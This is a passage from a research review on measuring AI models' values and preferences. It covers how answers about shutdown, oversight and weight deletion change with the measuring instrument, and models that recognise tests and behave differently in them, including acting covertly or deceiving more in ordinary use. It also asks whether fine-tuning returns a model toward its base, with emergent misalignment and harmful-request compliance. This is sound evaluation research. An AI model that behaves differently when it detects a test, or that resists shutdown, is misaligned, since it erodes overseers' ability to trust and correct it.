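| Differences between repetitions, and other noise | 31.1% |

Write $\sigma^2_{mo}$ for the variance in the third row (model by outcome) and $\sigma^2_{mio}$ for the variance in the fourth (model by instrument by outcome). The share of the model-specific signal that depends on the instrument is then

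$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \sigma^2_{mio}} = \frac{0.1963}{0.0279 + 0.1963} = 87.6\%$$

Some of this could arise by chance, because the instruments differ in precision. To check, Hung generated 200 artificial data sets of the same size in which each model had one fixed profile and the instrument made no difference. The same calculation on these data sets gave an average share of 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. The share in the real data stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes poorly suited to the verbal scale.

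The result comes from a one-author project at a research sprint in August 2026, and the main analysis covers only five of the eight models. It excludes Claude, Llama and Hermes (a model that Nous Research built on Llama's base weights) because the method requires a score in every cell and they had too many gaps. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and its scorable answers to direct questions about exchange rates were all zero. Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its answers on that instrument were also zero, and rescaling makes the few remaining answers look like large differences. That probably inflated the instrument effect somewhat, but the effect stayed large when Hung removed each instrument in turn.

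The narrow subject is the bigger limitation. Whether a model would rather lose its memory or do repetitive work is an odd question with no obvious right answer, and post-training may have given the model stock replies to some versions of it. A model's opinions on immigration, or the value it places on a cure for Alzheimer's disease, may well depend less on how they are measured, but nobody has run this design on such questions.

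The effect in the second row of the table is less of a problem for comparing a trained model with its base model than its size suggests. If an instrument makes every model look more accepting of shutdown, that effect cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's score from another's on the same instrument. The effect in the fourth row remains after this subtraction. The second-row effect also remains in a comparison with humans if the people answered a survey while the model played a points game.

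### Why repeating the question hardly helps

Generalisability theory also gives the reliability of designs that nobody has run. With $n_i$ instruments, $n_r$ repetitions of each and noise variance $\sigma^2_e$, the reliability of a model's profile is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r}}$$

For one instrument used once, this is $0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279)$, or 0.051. If two such studies used different instruments, their findings about how the models differ would be expected to correlate at only about 0.05. Published studies usually repeat their questions, but this helps little. Ten repetitions raise the value to 0.109, and infinitely many would raise it only to 0.124, because repetition reduces the noise but not the instrument effect.

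Using all five instruments with five repetitions gives 0.348. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for measurements used in decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same problem with simulated data in which language models grade English learners' written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, which most researchers would report as excellent. But the reliability across other acceptable prompts and models was 0.74. Running the same setup five times raised it to 0.78, while spreading four runs over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

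The estimate of 38 instruments is very rough. Kishore warns that variances estimated from only a few models or prompts are imprecise, and Hung's estimate of the lasting differences between models comes from five models. If the true variance between models were twice as large, about 19 instruments would be enough. The projection also assumes that new instruments would disagree with one another about as much as the current five instruments do.

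Another reason not to apply 0.051 to every comparison of values is that reliability depends on how much the models differ. These five had similar profiles, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 once averaged over instruments, which makes them harder to tell apart. A base model and an assistant may differ far more. If the lasting differences between models had ten times the variance and everything else stayed the same, one instrument used once would have a reliability of 0.35, and the full design would reach 0.84. But the instrument effect might grow too, since base models have particular trouble with some formats.

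### Oversight, deletion and the rest

The average hides large differences between outcomes. Hung also analysed each outcome separately to test whether the instruments agree on which models accept it more readily than others do. The table shows some of the resulting reliabilities, for five instruments and five repetitions.

| Outcome | Variance between models that holds across instruments | Variance that changes with the instrument | Reliability |
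|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Running as parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.255 |
| Deletion of the model's weights | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |

Only human oversight had a reliability above 0.80, at 0.894. This is encouraging for tracking whether training makes a model less willing to accept correction, one of the changes developers worry about most. However, 0.894 is the highest of 15 estimates from five models, so it is probably a bit too high. It also depends on having five instruments. By the same formula, one instrument used once would have a reliability of 0.36.

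Four outcomes had a reliability of zero: deletion of the weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. This does not mean that the models are indifferent to them. For deletion, the models differed a lot on individual instruments, but the differences on one instrument did not carry over to the others. The figure for parallel instances is instead low because the models hardly differed on that outcome, whichever instrument Hung used.

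### Instruments that agree and instruments that don't

Hung also averaged the profiles over all eight models and correlated the instruments with each other. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, so they are effectively one instrument. The numeric and verbal versions of the points game correlated at 0.86. But forced choice did not agree with either version of the points game, correlating at 0.01 with the numeric one and −0.29 with the verbal one.

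The negative sign is weak evidence, because with 15 outcomes, an observed correlation of −0.29 is compatible with true values from about −0.70 to 0.26. Hung also had to write new wording for pleasant outcomes on the verbal scale, and concedes that a mistake in its direction could have produced the negative result. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because results from the verbal scale would then have differed sharply from those on the numeric scale. A mistake affecting only some outcomes is harder to rule out. Even so, forced choice and the numeric scale show no relationship in a comparison that doesn't use the new wording.

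One plausible explanation is that the two formats measure different things. A forced choice compares two outcomes, while the points game compares an outcome with a goal the user has just given the model, so its result also depends on how strongly the model follows instructions. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness explains why some models took the points whatever pleasure was on offer. If so, part of the 87.6% is a real difference between two preferences that researchers call by the same name, and adding 33 more instruments would average them together without clarifying the result. It would be better to decide first which question matters, then vary the wording and format within it.

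Instruments can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Kishore gave the simulated graders a bias toward longer texts, and none of the checks for reliability or for agreement with human raters detected it. Under the theory, the shared bias counted as signal. Similarly, forced choice and self-prediction could agree at 0.99 because a model gives the same stock reply to both.

### Two models with the same base

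Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes share base weights and differ only in post-training, but their preference profiles correlated at just 0.05. Llama's profile correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of GPT, GLM and DeepSeek, none of which is built on Llama's weights. This suggests that base models don't largely determine these preferences.

Hung could score only 37.1% of Hermes's answers, largely because the output was malformed or ran into the length limit. Hermes's profile did not correlate above 0.26 with any model's, as one would expect if it were mostly noise. Hung therefore treats the comparison as consistent with a large role for post-training but does not claim to have established one. Taken at face value, the result would mean that post-training determines almost everything about such preferences, which would fit poorly with the evidence that reward models inherit leanings from the language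 models they started as. Running the pair again with a higher length limit would take little compute, and a usable answer would be valuable because few other comparisons hold the base model fixed so neatly.

### When a model recognises the test

All five of Hung's instruments have something in common, which is that they look like tests. Models can often tell. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of ordinary use and asked which were which. The models' scores ranked a random evaluation above a random ordinary conversation 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best, so current models can probably do better still. (Even this measurement depends on the way of asking: using the same questions for every model lowered the result by up to 8 points.)

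Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often. The paper defines the evaluation differential as $\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D$, where $P_T$ is the rate of some behaviour in tests and $P_D$ is its rate in ordinary use. No average of test scores can reveal this difference.

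A constant gap would do little harm to a measurement of drift, because it would cancel. With primes for the values after training,

$$P_T' - P_T = (P_D' - P_D) + (\mathrm{ED}' - \mathrm{ED})$$

Suppose a model deceives users 5% of the time both in tests and in ordinary use, and further training changes the rate to 2% in tests and 8% in ordinary use. Tests would then show deception falling by 3 points when it had actually risen by 3 points in ordinary use. The gap between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use is also unlikely to stay constant during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A checkpoint late in training may therefore look closer to people, or to its developer's ideals, partly because it detects that it is being tested.

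The format of a questionnaire can limit how far a model skews its answers to look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models a personality questionnaire twice, first asking for honest answers and then for answers that would make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the scores moved strongly toward socially desirable traits. They moved much less when the models had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering. The models were playing invented characters with known personalities, so the experiment shows how far each format lets models skew their answers when told to, but not how much they do so unprompted.

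Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments, however, provide some evidence that models' recognition of a test did not distort his results much. Two judge models rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they resembled a test. But among the 30 questions about self-interest, the more test-like ones showed no less drift than the others. The condition in which models mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, produced no drift. Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison, though, and did not study models that hide their drift on purpose.

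## Does further training move a model back toward its base model?

Finished assistants often get more training, such as fine-tuning for customer service or medical questions, continued reinforcement learning, or training on their own answers. Several research groups have proposed that such training partly undoes post-training and lets the base model's behaviour resurface. Testing this requires using the same instrument to measure the base model, the trained model and the model after further training. A few models do seem to move part of the way back, but it is much less clear that the base model is the reason.

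### A measure of return

Let $\mathbf t$ be the trained model's value profile, $\mathbf b$ the base model's and $\mathbf l$ the later model's. The gap is $\mathbf g = \mathbf b - \mathbf t$ and the drift is $\mathbf d = \mathbf l - \mathbf t$. Projecting the drift onto the line from the trained model to the base model gives the return:

$$R = \frac{\mathbf d \cdot \mathbf g}{\lVert \mathbf g \rVert^2}$$

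A return of 1 means the model has covered the whole distance along that line, 0 means none of the drift is toward the base model, and a negative value means the model has moved away from it. The rest of the drift, $\mathbf s = \mathbf d - R\,\mathbf g$, is a sideways shift. It can be large even when $R$ is 1, so a study should report both.

Suppose the profile has two values, with the trained model at (0, 0), the base model at (2, 0) and the later model at (1, 1). Then $R$ is 2/4, or one half. The sideways shift is (0, 1), which is as long as the shift toward the base model, (1, 0).

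In the same illustration, if the human profile is (0, 2), further training reduces the model's distance from people from 2 to about 1.41. If the human profile is (0, −2), the same move increases that distance from 2 to about 3.16. The return toward the base model is one half in both cases.

Measurement error can make a model appear to move back toward its base model when it hasn't, because the trained model's scores are used to calculate both the drift and the gap. If a researcher scores the trained model 5 points too low on some trait, the later model and the base model will both appear 5 points higher by comparison. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the trained model twice and using one set of scores for the drift and the other for the gap.

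Some studies report a correlation across traits instead of $R$. If every trait moved a tenth of the way back, the correlation would be 1, but $R$ would be only 0.1.

### Twenty-four traits in Qwen3.5-9B

Hunter, Terry and colleagues, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, came closest to measuring whether a model's value profile moves back toward its base model's. They tested models on 24 traits, including power-seeking, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. Each trait had at least 100 questions, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. They then tried to raise one trait at a time in four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and GRPO with the grade as the reward.

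To find changes that don't depend on the target, the researchers averaged each trait's change over the fine-tuning runs that targeted something else. On average, Qwen3.5-9B, an assistant from Alibaba, cared less about the user (−0.99), claimed sentience more (+0.72) and complied more with harmful requests (+0.56). These changes are in standard deviations, on a scale stretched at both ends, and they appeared after a single pass through 50 examples.

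Across the 24 traits, this average drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-9B. Trait scores tended to rise where the base model scored higher than the assistant and fall where it scored lower.

### A pull toward the middle of the scale

A correlation like this can arise even if the base model has nothing to do with the drift. Suppose an assistant scores 90, 50 and 10 on three traits and its base model scores 60, 50 and 40. If further training damages the assistant so that it scores 50 on all three, the drift is (−40, 0, +40) and the gap is (−30, 0, +30). The correlation is 1 and the return is 1.33, although the base model did not cause the drift. Post-training pushes many traits toward the ends of the scale, so almost any disturbance will move them roughly toward the base model's scores.

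Hunter and colleagues therefore controlled for the assistant's starting level on each trait. A standard way to do this is a partial correlation:

$$r_{dg\cdot t} = \frac{r_{dg} - r_{dt}\,r_{gt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dt}^2)(1-r_{gt}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{dg}$ is the correlation between drift and gap, and $r_{dt}$ and $r_{gt}$ are their correlations with the starting level. In effect, the partial correlation shows whether, among traits on which the assistant started at about the same level, those with a higher base score rose more. For example, if drift and gap each correlated with the starting level at −0.76, the correlation of 0.88 between them would fall to 0.72.

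With the control, the figure was 0.72, so a pull toward the middle explains some of the result but probably not most. The control also largely removes the problem of shared measurement error.

I would expect the cleanest evidence to come from training that targets no trait at all.

Hunter and colleagues ran three such fine-tunes on data built in the same way but designed to elicit "nothing in particular". The shifts were smaller (−0.34 for caring about the user and +0.15 for claiming sentience), and their correlation with the gap was 0.43. With only 24 traits, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.71, and the estimate does not control for the starting level.

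### Reasons for doubt about the Qwen result

The choice of training runs may have inflated the 0.88. Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that failed to raise the trait they targeted, which left 19 fine-tuning runs for Qwen3.5-9B. Four of the five excluded runs were meant to make the model more agreeable, more caring toward users or animals, or more honest and humble. They kept the runs for narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking. Averaging the remaining runs could easily lower the score for caring about the user, whatever the base model's score was.

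Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B went through the same fine-tuning as the assistant. The side effects of training had an average pairwise correlation of 0.69 across the three models. A base model can't move back toward itself, so some of the assistant's apparent return is probably an effect this data has on any model. Subtracting the base model's drift from the assistant's would show how much of the return remains.

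The finding also comes from a single assistant, with one training run per trait and reasoning switched off. The reasoning setting could matter a lot, because Kaplan's fine-tunes of the same model mostly showed their effect only with reasoning off. In that mode, his harmless fine-tune raised the share of aligned answers about self-interest from 82.8% to 87.8%, so neutral training doesn't always make this model behave worse.

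*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found no steady direction in how likely models were to name particular animals during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Some probabilities rose, others fell, and a few spiked and then came back. Animals with a higher initial probability fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. This is partly expected, since a probability near zero has little room to move. Because traits can shift even on neutral data, a study needs several neutral runs before it can call a change in one trait a return toward the base model.

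### Do traits change together as they do in people?

Some human traits go together, so narcissistic people, for instance, tend to be less honest and less humble. Hunter and colleagues asked whether training one trait in a model shifts the others in the same pattern. They matched the 24 traits to concepts from personality psychology and had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the side effects of training from known human correlations. The predictions correlated at 0.32 with the actual side effects, about half the level of agreement between the models.

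Some predictions were far off. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable (−0.52) and more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84), the opposite of the human pattern. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, as predicted, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

Even a perfect match to the human pattern would not show that the models were becoming more like people. Correlations only describe which traits change together, so a model could follow the human pattern exactly while becoming more narcissistic than almost anyone.

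### A shared direction away from the base model

The activation shifts that Hunter and colleagues measured in an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base, are little help in detecting a return toward the base model. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction common to all 24 fine-tuned versions. Two shifts with only that part in common would have a cosine of about 0.27. The actual cosines for all 276 pairs were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

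Even with the shared part removed, traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, did not point in opposite directions any more than random pairs did (p = 0.68). Of the six groups of traits found in the models' behaviour, only the empathy group reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

All of these shifts start at the base model, so they show how training moves a model away from it. Nobody seems to have checked whether fine-tuning an assistant again moves it back along the same direction.

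### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known theory of how models return toward their base model. It defines a model as elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than alignment training did, returns it close to where it was before that training.

Their measure of distance comes from data compression. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because text with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Text with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. A model that gets worse at compressing its alignment data is forgetting that data.

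Their theorem concerns a large dataset $\mathcal D_1$ (pretraining), a smaller one $\mathcal D_2$ (alignment) and a much smaller third one that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, compression gets worse on both of the others, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model therefore loses the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

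$$F \propto |\mathcal D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{model}} \,\|\, P_{\mathcal D_i})$$

The theorem assumes the model learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the latest data usually has an outsized effect. It also assumes the data follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

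They ran two kinds of experiment. To test resistance, they saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and trained each on answers generated by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and others substantial (0.1666 against 0.2346). This is only moderate evidence that models tend to move back toward earlier checkpoints, because the later checkpoint has had more training and the two sets of answers may not be equally hard to predict.

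To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the first kind started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed and levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing the pretraining distribution. The early fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

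The rebound experiment cannot clearly distinguish a return to the base model from learning the new data, because a model trained on unsafe conversations should become less safe whatever its base model was like. The profile is also a single score, so every drop in safety counts as a return, and the experiment cannot detect changes of any other kind.

### Does the pull lead to the base model?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the same behaviour. They derive how the share of aligned answers, $s$, changes during supervised fine-tuning, and split the change into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current answers. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

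$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -s\,N_+ + (1-s)\,N_-$$

The narrowness of the aligned answers, $N_+$, is the chance that two of them continue with the same token, and $N_-$ is the same chance for the other answers. The force is zero at $s = N_-/(N_+ + N_-)$, which is one half if both kinds of answer are equally varied. If the aligned answers are mostly one stock refusal, with $N_+ = 0.6$ and $N_- = 0.2$, it is zero at one quarter.

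The base model does not appear in this formula. The pull is toward a mixture of aligned and unaligned answers, which is close to the pull toward the middle that Hunter and colleagues had to control for. (The full version includes a term for how much training on one text changes the predictions for another, and pretraining may well shape that term.)

The experiments fit this account fairly well. After Huang and colleagues made models misaligned, the models recovered within a few steps of benign training, just as safe models quickly became unsafe. Models trained on narrower safe answers lost their safety faster, even when the later data was Alpaca, which has little to do with safety. The size of the alignment dataset alone would not predict this difference.

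A model can have a return of 1 on a behavioural profile and still have lasting differences from its starting model in ways the profile doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues also trained models toward a trait, reversed the training until the score was back at its original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the trait. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews.

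Fine-tuning on benign data can make a model less safe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tuned a model with some safety training on 1,000 to 10,000 Alpaca examples. Harmfulness changed little at first, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. The plateau resembles the one Ji and colleagues found, but the slow start differs from their result. A plateau is evidence of a return to the base model only if it is at the base model's own score. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples, and proposes that those furthest from the model's current predictions contribute most to reversion.

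### Is emergent misalignment a return?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that a model fine-tuned on insecure code loses its alignment training rather than acquiring new bad values. He compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version after further fine-tuning on insecure code. At each layer, he took the line from the base model's average activations to the instruction-tuned model's and projected all three models' activations onto it, which is very close to computing $R$. In early layers the misaligned model stayed near the instruction-tuned one, but in deeper layers it moved gradually toward the base model.

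The models' token probabilities showed the same pattern. The base and misaligned models assigned similarly high probabilities to the tokens of a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned model assigned much lower ones.

These results come from one model family, and the projection leaves out any movement off the line. Giordani also measured the activations on the same insecure code the misaligned model had trained on, so part of the shift may reflect the code rather than the model's character.

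Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned and pretrained models across many more questions and found only a loose match. On 320 questions about harm, the scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The average correlation across questions was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Some of that correlation would exist even if the models had not moved back toward the pretrained model, because almost any model gives harmful answers to certain questions.

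Changing the base model is a stronger test, because if harmful fine-tuning mainly brought back the base model's behavior, starting from a better-behaved base model should lead to less misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after each of three harmful fine-tunes, including one whose pretraining had contained extra text about well-behaved AI. This result fits poorly with a simple return to the base model.

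Training on harmless data gave the idea more support. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* further trained assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry text. Their value alignment weakened, but models whose developers had introduced the desired character from the start of pretraining stayed better aligned than the others. This early start did not protect their resistance to jailbreaks. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, and mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. So pretraining seems to affect where a model drifts under harmless training, but strongly harmful data can override that effect.

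### Long reinforcement learning and repeated self-training

Reinforcement learning that starts from a base model can only move away from it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked this change in one model with a sparse autoencoder. The overlap between the features active in the model and those active at the start fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, with the largest changes in the last layers. Testing whether further training moves a model back toward its base would require starting from an assistant and repeatedly comparing it with the base model during training.

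Training logs usually can't fill this gap. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), long runs sometimes became unstable and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped. The developers then replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model. After such a reset, a low KL value means only that the model is close to where it was at the reset.

Repeated self-training has had more attention. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, and then trained each generation on the previous one's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded with supervised fine-tuning. With free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. But every generation restarted from the initial model, so the fading is partly a result of the experiment's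 design.

Roe and colleagues found that traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation continued from the last one and trained with DPO. This is the clearest case of movement away from a starting point, but it is not very surprising. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so training rewarded differences from the initial model. When each generation restarted from the initial model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. This contrast fits Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO preserves an earlier preference better than a second round of supervised fine-tuning does.

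*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a theory that repeated self-training amplifies whatever biases a learner started with. For an assistant, these include biases from post-training, so the theory doesn't predict a return to the base model in particular. *Break Step* (2026) found slow drift away from the first generation in five of eight models, but it measured how predictable and varied the text was, not the models' values.

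### Which measurements have registered a return

| Measurement | Has it registered a return to the base model? |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model | Not tried on an assistant after further training |
| Token probabilities | Yes, for a harmful answer in one Qwen model |
| Log-ratios of one-word answers | Not tried |
| Activations | Yes, in the deeper layers of the same Qwen model |
| Scored free-text answers | Yes, in Qwen3.5-9B, while emergently misaligned models matched their base only loosely |
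| Human value surveys | Not tried |
| Fitted utility functions | Not tried |

KL divergence would be the easiest missing measurement to add. A researcher could compute $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{later} \,\|\, \text{base})$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{base})$ on the same prompts and check whether the first is smaller. Doing this for the neutral fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B would show whether the return in its traits also appears in its text as a whole. Measuring a return with utility functions is harder because nobody has yet fitted one to a base model, so the base point $\mathbf b$ is unknown.
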